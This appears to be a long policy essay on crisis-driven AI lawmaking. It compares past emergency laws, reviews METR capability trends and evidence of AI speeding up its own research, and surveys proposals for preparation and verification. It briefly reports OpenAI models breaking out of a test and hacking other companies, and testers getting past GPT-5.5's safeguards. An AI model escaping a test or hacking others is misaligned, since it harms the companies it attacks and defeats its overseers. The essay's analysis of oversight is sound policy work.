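Finance is only one field, and American politics has unusual features, so it helps to look further.

| Shock | Time until the law | Earlier drafts | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 45 days to the USA PATRIOT Act | Surveillance proposals that had drawn heavy criticism | Most temporary powers became permanent in 2006; Congress added limits in 2015; three powers lapsed in 2020 |
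| Thalidomide, front-page news in the US on 15 July 1962 | 87 days to the drug amendments | A Senate bill of 1961, after long hearings | The core survives, with faster routes to approval added later |
| Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | 153 days to two conventions | Voluntary guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Both remain in force |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 674 days to Dodd-Frank | Plans for parts of it, such as a consumer agency | Much survives, but regulators and Congress have loosened important parts |

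The PATRIOT Act comes closest to what people fear from a rushed AI law. It gave investigators wider powers to tap phones, obtain business records and search homes without telling the owner straight away. *PATRIOT Act*, by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the law, notes that many of the law's provisions had been proposed before and heavily criticised, and that Congress then passed them with little debate and without the usual committee reports. One House committee had unanimously approved a narrower bill, but party leaders replaced it overnight with one closer to what the administration wanted.

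Regret over the Patriot Act came fairly soon. Butch Otter, an Idaho Republican, had been the only member to argue against it on the House floor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience*. In July 2003 the House voted overwhelmingly for his amendment to undo part of the Act, but the amendment never became law.

Few members of Congress had imagined the Act's most controversial use. From 2006 the NSA relied on Section 215, the part about business records, to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. After a leak exposed the programme in 2013, a federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Supporters can fairly say that other parts of the Act were useful, especially those that let intelligence officers and criminal investigators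 share information.

The drug amendments of 1962 were almost as quick but have a far better reputation. Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was going badly. When newspapers reported how close the country had come to disaster, Congress passed a revised version unanimously.

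The new law made companies prove that a drug works before selling it. This had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kefauver's main concern had been high prices, but Congress dropped the parts of his bill that dealt with them. The drug law therefore has nearly every feature Romano warns about, since Congress panicked and adopted a ready-made measure designed for another purpose. Yet when the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products from before 1962, it found about 1,000 of them ineffective. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year, though other researchers replied that drug discovery was slowing in other countries too.

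After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two treaties in only five months. One requires a country to report a nuclear accident promptly if radiation may cross its borders, and the other arranges help for a country that asks for it. The Soviet Union had said nothing about Chernobyl for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had voluntary guidelines on both subjects, and government experts turned them into treaty texts in about four weeks.

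But these were the easy parts. A treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves took until 1994, and it has no penalties and relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

The response to the financial crisis of 2008 also had a fast part and a slow part. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund for banks 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed, but took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act. Dodd-Frank fits poorly with the view that speed is the main problem, because it took more than seven times as long as the drug amendments and is much more disputed.

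People also disagree about what counts as success. Chatham House, a British policy institute, studied how past crises might guide the response to an AI crisis. It considers the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis a success because governments coordinated quickly and built oversight that has lasted. Romano calls much the same body of law misguided because she judges it by whether it fits the causes of the crisis and is worth its cost. After an AI shock, a government could coordinate quickly with others and build lasting oversight, yet adopt rules that don't fit the causes or aren't worth their cost.

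### What separated the better laws from the worse

The drug law and the nuclear conventions seem to have gone best and the PATRIOT Act worst, with Dodd-Frank somewhere in between. Four cases can't settle much, though, and the choice of cases affects the answer.

What had happened to each draft seems to matter more than having one ready, which can't explain the difference because all four had drafts of some kind. Kefauver's bill had been debated for more than a year, and specialists had written the nuclear guidelines with no emergency to deal with. The surveillance proposals had also been debated, but they had been rejected, and the attacks let officials try again without answering the objections. A shock can win votes for a good proposal that lacked them, as it did for the American education act of 1958, but it can just as easily do the same for a bad one.

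Even a good plan may turn into a worse law when it is rushed. Before the pandemic, the British government had worked out a reform of insolvency law, and in 2020 it hurried a version through Parliament. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* concludes that the new law departed from the plan in important and undesirable ways. The government had decided what protection struggling companies should get, but nobody had properly worked out how it would fit with the existing rules, so officials had to settle that in a few weeks.

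Expert bodies made a clearer difference. The FDA was already reviewing new drugs when the 1962 law gave it a stricter test to apply. The atomic energy agency gave rival governments somewhere to negotiate. Chatham House similarly finds that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones from nothing. Its example of failure is Covid-19, when the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything, governments argued about where the virus came from, and experts became political targets. Governments agreed on few binding international rules, despite several million deaths.

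The PATRIOT Act is a partial exception, because the FBI and the NSA were expert bodies too, but they also received the new powers. Expert advice probably helps more when the experts aren't the law's main beneficiaries. That could be difficult to arrange with AI, because so many of the experts work for developers.

The cases suggest that some laws can work without a correct diagnosis of the crisis. In August 1986 Soviet officials blamed Chernobyl mostly on the reactor's operators, and only in 1992 did the atomic energy agency's advisers put much more weight on the reactor's design. The early misdiagnosis didn't damage the notification treaty, because a duty to report accidents is useful whatever causes them. Rules on bank capital, however, work only if regulators have correctly guessed which assets are dangerous. After an AI shock, a hurried duty to report incidents would therefore be safer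 than a hurried rule about how developers must train their models.

### Would expiry dates help?

Romano would let Congress act in a crisis but require it to review the law later. Each crisis law would expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed it. The law would state in advance how to judge its results, for instance by whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for loans. A panel of independent experts, chosen for that law, would recommend keeping, changing or dropping it, and Congress would have to vote on the recommendation by a set date. Romano would also let agencies exempt some companies from a rule, so that people could compare their results with those of other companies.

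Congress could adopt the method at any time. In the late 1970s, 35 American states adopted laws that made agencies expire unless legislators renewed them. The reviews closed no major agency but improved how some agencies worked. Several states gave up the reviews because their part-time legislators had no time for them, so Romano wants an outside panel. Coffee objected that she criticises Congress for acting without evidence but offers a remedy that also has little evidence. The objection is reasonable, and Romano concedes that the studies are few and mostly qualitative.

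The PATRIOT Act is the best real test. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. Romano thinks the act got expiry dates, while Sarbanes-Oxley did not, because members of both parties were uneasy about the act's new powers and it didn't carry a legislator's name. At the first review, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen sections permanent. Later reviews achieved little until 2015, when the remaining powers lapsed for a day before Congress limited them in the USA FREEDOM Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*.

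The difference in 2015 was the leak two years earlier. For most of the preceding decade, legislators had been renewing Section 215 while the public, and many of the legislators themselves, had no idea how the NSA was using it. Bendix and Quirk (2015) see no easy institutional fix in *Secrecy and negligence*, a study of how Congress lost control of domestic surveillance. An expiry date forces legislators to vote again, but it can't ensure that they know how the law is being used. This is a serious problem for any AI law whose tests and results are classified, as the hacking test in the June 2026 order is.

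A law can also expire without anyone deciding that it is no longer needed. Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020 because the House and Senate couldn't agree on a wider set of reforms, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Investigators could still use the old powers in cases that had begun before that date.

Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, had worried that a minority in Congress could destroy a popular programme just by blocking its renewal. Under his proposal, experts would still review the programme and Congress would still vote, but the programme would continue if Congress did nothing. Romano would rather keep the expiry date and stop a minority from blocking the vote.

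Romano's version is the better choice for anyone who mainly fears a bad AI law that never goes away. Those who expect Coffee's cycle should prefer Breyer's, because the industry can plan its lobbying around an expiry date, and by then the public will probably be thinking about something else.

Legislators may also use expiry dates to make a bad bill look acceptable. *Parliament, the Pandemic, and Constitutional Principle in the United Kingdom*, a study of the British Coronavirus Act of 2020, notes that governments sometimes offer expiry clauses as concessions with no realistic prospect of changing anything. A legislator who votes for a doubtful power because it is temporary should ask who will review it and what they will be allowed to see.

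### The harm done in calm years

Any comparison of laws written in a crisis with laws written in calm has a selection problem. Researchers can see the faults of laws that passed after a crisis more easily than they can study the laws that failed in quiet years or count the people those laws would have protected. The laws that did pass in quiet years aren't a fair sample either, because many were too modest or too popular with industry to meet much resistance.

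Kelsey could hold back thalidomide, for example, because a 1938 law made companies show that a drug was safe before selling it. Congress had passed that law after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. Britain had no such disaster and no such law, and its doctors could prescribe thalidomide for more than three years. A study of American drug laws alone would include two hurried statutes with some obvious defects, but not the British children who were injured partly because Britain had not legislated during a period of calm.

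Finance has a similar history. Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, studied ten famous booms and busts and found that governments tended to loosen rules and supervision during the booms. *Regulation, financial crises and liberalization traps* describes how a long wave of deregulation, between the reforms of the 1930s and those after 2008, preceded financial crises in many countries. The timing doesn't prove that deregulation caused the crises, but it weakens the case that governments regulate more wisely in calm times.

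Laws written in calm can be careless too. In December 2000, when there was no crisis, Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) from regulation. The measure was part of a huge spending bill and got almost no debate. Eight years later the insurer AIG, which had sold such contracts on an enormous scale, needed a government rescue.

This weakens the third premise of the argument for preparing AI rules early, that officials write worse rules in a hurry than in calm. The premise may well be true of the same officials writing the same law, but in calm they often wouldn't have written that law, or would have written a much weaker one. California's record on AI fits this fairly well. With no disaster to create pressure for SB 1047, the governor vetoed it, and the law that passed a year later mainly required disclosure. No one can yet say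 whether California avoided a clumsy law or missed a chance to prevent something terrible, and if nothing terrible happens there, people will probably go on disagreeing about it.

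## Does AI move too fast for careful rules after a shock?

AI probably moves too fast for a slow law written after a shock, but not for every kind of rule. The best models can become several times more capable between the time a law passes and the time it takes effect. But governments can act within days and change their rules later. The fourth premise of the argument for preparing early is that governments can't count on fixing bad rules later. This is true of some dangers but not most.

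### Disclosure first, tests later

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives a developer's view of the timing problem by comparing governments to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act.

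Anthropic faced the Collingridge dilemma in 2023 and 2024. It suspected that models might one day escape their developers' control or help people make biological weapons, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law would quite likely have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first, expecting legislators to use the disclosed evidence to write narrower laws once the dangers were clear.

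By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear, mainly because of Mythos. He wanted outsiders to test every large new model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He worried that governments' early efforts were "at least a year out of step" with the technology, but he didn't want legislators to go further than the evidence supported. He thought tougher rules might be needed if models came to threaten humanity as a whole, but he would not write them yet.

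This is a sensible response to the dilemma, because a disclosure rule is useful even if the forecasts behind it are wrong. But it takes two rounds of lawmaking, and the second has to happen when there is the least time. The first round had barely begun when Amodei called for binding tests, as California's disclosure law had been in force for only about five months. Officials were alarmed about Mythos mostly because of information Anthropic had chosen to give them.

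### How much can change in eighteen months?

In 2024, Anthropic said governments had eighteen months to act. If a law takes that long to come into force after a shock, a measure of AI's abilities that doubles every seven months will double about 2.6 times (18 ÷ 7) and end up about six times as high. If the measure doubles every five months, it will double 3.6 times and end up about twelve times as high.

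The seven-month figure comes from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR gives each model more than 200 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, since models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. Sixfold growth would take the horizon from two hours to twelve.

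METR (2026) added harder tasks in January 2026 and recalculated the trend. The last column below applies each doubling time to an eighteen-month wait.

| Models included | Tasks used | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Old tasks | 196 days (METR calls this seven months) | About 7 times |
| Since 2023 | Old tasks | 165 days | About 10 times |
| Since 2023 | New tasks | 131 days | About 18 times |
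| Since 2024 | New tasks | 89 days | About 70 times |

Estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the starting year and the choice of tasks, so a single figure can mislead. The newest figures are also the least reliable. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months before, but that the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

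The length of the wait matters as much as the doubling time. A measure that doubles every seven months grows by about 6 percent in eighteen days, which is how long the Commerce Department's order against Fable lasted. It would grow by about a third in the 87 days that Congress took to pass the drug amendments of 1962, and about ninefold in the 22 months before Dodd-Frank. Judged only by timing, a hurried law is better than a careful one. A law can be both quick and careful after a shock only if someone did most of the work on it beforehand.

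### Does six times the ability mean six times the danger?

A sixfold rise in the time horizon could mean much less than six times the danger. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself lists some differences from real work: a computer can score every task, few tasks punish mistakes, and none involve dealing with other agents. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low standard. METR's trend for 80 percent success is just as steep, but the tasks are much shorter.

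The most serious criticism compares the chart with data from real workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. If a law arrived eighteen months late, AI might therefore have changed less in that time than the chart implies.

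But danger can also rise faster than test scores. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a British government test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would have taken an expert about 20 hours. A model that got stuck at step 25 would be of little use to an unskilled criminal, but a slightly better one could complete the attack.

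The danger also depends on who can use a model, whether its safeguards work, and how quickly possible victims repair their systems, so legislators can't calculate the risk from a doubling time alone. But they can reasonably expect that a law will end up governing models quite different from the ones they had in mind when they wrote it.

### Rules that came too early

Amodei's example of the opposite mistake comes from his own company, Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy ties the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. He says that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Anthropic has run into this problem several times. It could rewrite its policy because the policy was voluntary, but a law is much harder to change.

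Making rules easy to rewrite also makes them easier to weaken. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus under the third level. It had by then broadly described which abilities would require the fourth level, but had not set out the detailed warning signs it originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. An outsider would have found it hard to tell whether the change was a sensible correction or a weakening of the rules.

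Specific tests go out of date especially fast. If a law in March 2025 had required developers to measure their models with METR's original tasks, the results would have been informative at first. Little more than a year later, the best models were too good for even METR's expanded set of tasks to measure well.

The European Union's AI Act is the largest example of rules written early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a language model. The draft sorted AI systems by their purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. General-purpose models fitted badly into this scheme because they have no single purpose, which is why they later needed separate rules. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates:

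- February 2025: the bans.
- August 2025: the duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- August 2026: the Commission's power to enforce those duties. Most of the high-risk duties were also due to start then.
- December 2027 and August 2028: the new dates for the high-risk duties, which an amendment postponed in July 2026. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

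European legislators added the rules for general-purpose models in response to a shock, but those rules took effect more than two years before the high-risk duties, which officials had drafted in calmer conditions. Starting early on the high-risk duties didn't bring them into force on time. Even the faster rules were slow compared with the technology. By Lee's figures, the model behind the original ChatGPT could manage tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds, while GPT-5, released in the month the general-purpose duties began, could manage tasks that took about three hours.

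The early bill was still useful, because legislators could add the new rules to it when ChatGPT arrived. Starting from nothing would probably have taken longer. Legislators also made one part of the Act easy to correct. A general-purpose model is subject to extra requirements if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can change that number without a new law. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. By contrast, the Act itself set the dates for the high-risk rules, so postponing them took an amendment.

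### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If recursive self-improvement has begun, governments may have even less time than past trends imply. The evidence from 2026 conflicts, partly because different people measured different things.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed a person's input. It also reports that the company's index of 92 tests had risen about 30 percent faster since April, a difference small enough to be chance, though it could also reflect a real speed-up. DeepMind's report also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

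At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up Google's model development, as Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports. His claim contradicts the October report less than it seems to, because he was talking about AI that helps people build the next model, while the report was about whether the whole research process had become significantly faster. Google had also released newer models in the meantime. But he was explaining Google's recovery while investors were worried about its AI spending, so the report probably deserves more weight than the interview.

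The evidence from Anthropic points more clearly to acceleration. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called that number very uncertain and said the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

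In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave much higher estimates, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR reasonably treated this as very weak evidence, since METR (2026) had found such estimates quite unreliable in an earlier study of programmers. Early-2025 AI had made those programmers' tasks take 19 percent longer, though later results suggested that newer tools probably saved time.

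Outsiders can't check much of METR's work at Anthropic, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. This is discouraging for Amodei's plan to start with disclosure and add tests later, because Anthropic itself had campaigned for disclosure.

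Some of the conflict may come from treating research as a single skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Twenty models and 24 human experts worked on eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

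But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments. They found many combinations of known methods, but no component that was new to the field. The problems were also tidier than real research, because the models could see their scores. When the researchers hid the scores from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

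Models therefore seem to be getting much faster at finding good answers, while the quality of those answers improves at the same rate as before. How much this speeds up AI development depends on whether progress comes mostly from patient searching or from new ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a case where searching wasn't enough. Volunteers had already cut the training time of a small language model from 45 minutes to under two, and the best of six AI models improved on that by only about 1.5 percent. That was in July, and more capable models have come out since.

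AI has probably sped up work at Anthropic by a meaningful but uncertain amount, with people still directing it. If METR's time horizon also started growing twice as fast, its doubling time would fall from seven months to three and a half. An eighteen-month wait would then allow about 35-fold growth instead of sixfold. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. If it were right, legislators would lose about nineteen months, slightly more than the eighteen-month wait.

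### When is it really too late?

A late rule usually leaves people with too little protection for a time, but it is completely too late only if nobody can reverse what happened in the meantime.

The clearest case of rules coming too late is a law passed after an artificial pandemic, which might prevent the next one but couldn't help the people who had already died. Amodei expects biological risks to be harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. In March 2025, a group of experts advising California made a similar point about AI in general. In their draft, quoted in Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report*, they warned of "potentially irreversible harms" and said that the opportunity to set up good rules might not last.

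Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied. In April 2026 DeepSeek said its newest model was three to six months behind the best models. If that gap holds and Chinese developers keep publishing their weights, a dangerous ability could be freely available within about half a year of first appearing. A law restricting that ability would be at least a year late if it took eighteen months to take effect. The government could no longer control the model by then, but it could still protect the likely targets, for instance by paying hospitals to repair their computer systems.

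Preventing someone from gaining power is easier than taking it back. Amodei suggests that judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, to keep a government from using AI to entrench itself. That safeguard has to exist before anyone seizes power, because whoever did so could refuse to accept it afterward. He thinks AI companies could also gain too much power, and mentions the East India Company, a trading firm that came to act like a state.

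Most mistakes in a first AI rule are less serious than these. A regulator can raise a reporting threshold that turns out to be too low, replace a test that has become too easy, or allow the release of a model it held back for no good reason. Some of the harm may still be permanent. If officials unnecessarily delay a drug that AI helped discover, patients may die waiting. In medicine, where approval already typically takes seven or eight years, Amodei worries more about slow regulators than about missed risks.

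Correcting a rule also depends on someone noticing that it has failed, and developers can release models faster than testers can check them. Before GPT-5.5 came out, British government testers found a general way around its safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the testers couldn't verify the final version. A law that required such a test without making the developer wait for the result would also allow a model to be released before testers had verified it.

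## What can be prepared before the shock?

A government can do most of the slow work on AI rules before a shock. It can hire experts, decide what companies must report, draft agreements and work out how to check that other countries keep them. Officials in a hurry would then have careful work to draw on. This is the usual reply to the argument that careful rules will come too late. It is convincing for information and expertise, which help in almost any crisis, but less so for emergency powers, which a government can misuse, and for detailed plans, which may not fit the crisis that happens.

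### Treaties in a drawer

The fullest international plan comes from Chatham House, the British policy institute. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that binding global rules on frontier AI are close to impossible at present. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it sees little to gain from a treaty. China can't accept inspections that would let outsiders see its model weights and training methods. Countries such as Britain want American investment and access to the best models, so they are reluctant to be strict. The United Nations can't force anyone to comply, and working by consensus tends to weaken its agreements. Countries also increasingly disagree about basic facts, including whose evidence to trust.

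A crisis could break this deadlock by making inaction more expensive than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues compared the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, a 2017 cyberattack called WannaCry, and Covid-19. They concluded that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it meets four conditions:

- The problem is undeniable, as when infrastructure fails or people die.
- The harm falls about equally on all the major powers, so that none of them can simply blame another or take advantage.
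- It happens in a field where people already trust the experts, such as finance.
- Governments already have an institution through which to coordinate.

The financial crisis met all four, and WannaCry met some. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and locked British hospitals out of patient records, although Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. Britain responded by centralising how it handles cyberattacks. Little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act.

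By these standards, the Hugging Face breach was a poor opportunity for a treaty. Its cause was fairly clear, and people generally trust cybersecurity experts, but an American company's models had harmed another company, which gave Beijing little reason to negotiate. A simultaneous failure of the world's banks would be a much better opportunity, though it would do far more harm.

The main proposal is to write "off-the-shelf" agreements now. There is a precedent in environmental law, where the United States led the drafting of an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments were ready to agree on one in 2016. An AI version would have a fixed core of obligations, plus separate modules for different crises. Existing bodies would enforce it where possible. Governments would also agree on "red lines", meaning AI risks they all consider unacceptable.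 Crossing one, for instance by using AI to design a biological weapon, would trigger an agreed procedure for warning other countries.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want hotlines between governments, joint teams to investigate who or what caused a crisis, and ways for developers to shut down their systems. Each government would have emergency powers that take effect under conditions set in advance, such as the power to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a system. Courts and legislators would monitor how officials use these powers.

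The deadlock could block the drafts too. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that drafting commits nobody to anything, so governments could leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until later. But those are the questions that divide governments, and the plan elsewhere requires a draft to settle enforcement at least in general terms. Ready-made text will probably help most with the easier subjects, as it did after Chernobyl, when governments agreed within months on reporting accidents but took years to agree on reactor safety. Wilkinson and colleagues call their plan "explicitly second-best", which seems fair.

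### Information and people

Preparation is easier within a single country because no rival has to agree. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost anything on being able to regulate well later, because hiring scarce experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. A government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late for a measured response.

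There are two kinds of disclosure rules. Transparency rules require a company to publish information, which lets academics and journalists check it. Reporting rules require the company to give information to a government agency in confidence, so they can cover trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Neither kind has to be a great burden. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

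Employees are another source of information. California's AI law protects whistleblowers only if their job involves dealing with catastrophic risks. Employees may also have no legal violation to report. For example, releasing a model as capable as Mythos without warning would probably have been legal. A bill in Congress would protect anyone at an AI company who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not it was illegal.

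Someone in government then has to understand the reports. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the full version of the 23 recommendations, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, had earlier proposed a staff of 184. CAISI would place some of its staff inside frontier developers and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official.

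A direct line from the government's technical experts to its decision-makers may matter more than funding. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, yet the department cut off the model. If that is right, the right department already had the expertise it needed in June 2026, but the testers' view didn't decide the matter.

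Winter and Bullock would add a reserve corps of private experts the government could call up in an emergency, much as Bob Work suggested in 2017. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers want agencies to write contingency plans for particular AI disasters and rehearse them with the companies. They also want a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary testing fails. All three are enthusiastic about AI and fear that a badly handled disaster would set it back for decades, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

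The largest gap in public information is about AI that does AI research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the first disclosure laws don't focus on how far companies have automated this work. The Institute for Progress would like companies to publish figures such as how often a person reviews the AI's work and how much better their internal models are than their public ones. It doesn't want a law to require this and hopes employees and industry bodies will press for it instead. That seems optimistic, given how much Anthropic, one of the more open developers, held back when METR examined its data in the autumn.

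### Checking that others keep their promises

The Institute for Progress defines pacing fairly narrowly. Experts would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research or wider use of existing AI. The threat of legal action might be enough to enforce this within one country, but rival countries would each need to know that the other wasn't cheating. With today's technology, that would require intrusive inspections or shutting down whole data centers.

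Several less drastic methods are in development. A meter could record how much power a data center draws, which would give some idea of the kind of work it is doing. Chips could confirm how their owner has used them. An inspector could re-run a small sample of a data center's computations to see whether the results match. A trusted AI could examine secret files, answer one agreed question about them, and then have its memory wiped. None of these methods is ready, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them.

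The Institute for Progress therefore proposes a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and the industry, to build test hardware and eventually a data center whose work outsiders can verify. Its best idea is a contest, because a verification method tested only on honest users isn't worth much. Teams would run real AI work on small clusters of chips under mock agreements, with prizes for cheating undetected and for catching cheats.

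Project Vela, which ARPA ran to check that the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 nuclear test ban, is a good precedent from the years after Sputnik. For the largest data centers, verification technology might partly answer Goertzel and Pitt's objection that AGI research is harder to detect than a nuclear test. It can't help with data centers nobody knows about, so under the plan, intelligence agencies would also look for hidden ones.

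### What if the danger never comes?

Both plans try to limit what a society loses if the fears turn out to be wrong. The Institute for Progress tests each proposal against five criteria. The proposal should:

1. target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger proves unlikely;
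4. not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Some of the recommendations meet these criteria easily. AI tools could find and repair flaws in the free software that hospitals and power companies depend on. The government could spend $80 million a year looking for new diseases in wastewater and among travellers, which would be useful even if AI never helps anyone make a virus. CAISI's proposed budget is also small, less than half the average of $200 million a year that Anthropic is paying Accenture for evaluations.

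Other preparations are less clearly low-regret. The Institute for Progress wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which it thinks could help extend America's lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. A longer lead would give American developers more time for safety work. But the institute also wants Washington to write joint safety guidelines with Beijing, and Chinese state media have already called a similar combination of pacing and chip controls an attempt to hold China back. If the danger then proved small, the United States would have given up sales and goodwill for little benefit.

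Winter and Bullock limit the burden differently, by placing almost all of it on taxpayers rather than on innovation. They say so much is at stake that a measure is worth funding even if it has a 95 percent chance of being useless. This is reasonable for a testing body, but it goes too far as a general rule, because it would also justify thousands of other measures with the same odds, more than a government can attend to.

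Jack Clark (2026) welcomed the 23 recommendations in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, and wrote that adopting them would give countries, especially the United States, more options. That is probably the best way to think about them, since most don't require anyone to decide yet how dangerous AI is.

### What exists already

American states have done more of this work than Congress. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules, lists four states with laws on frontier AI:

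| State | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York | Frontier developers publish safety frameworks | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Independent audits every year | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Connecticut | Internal channels for reporting risks, and whistleblower protection | Adopted |

According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken out of a test and hacked other companies. The public learned about the incident partly because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

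The main testing bodies are CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which sometimes test a model together before its release. Winter and Bullock put the British institute's funding at about ten times CAISI's. Britain is therefore unusually well prepared to understand frontier models for a country with few companies to regulate.

Britain also wants to lead on international rules. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", his office said in a statement. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and Britain will pursue the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which has the advantage of including both the United States and China. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right about the deadlock, though, the compact will be voluntary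 or vague unless something frightening happens first. It could still supply agreed wording for a later treaty.

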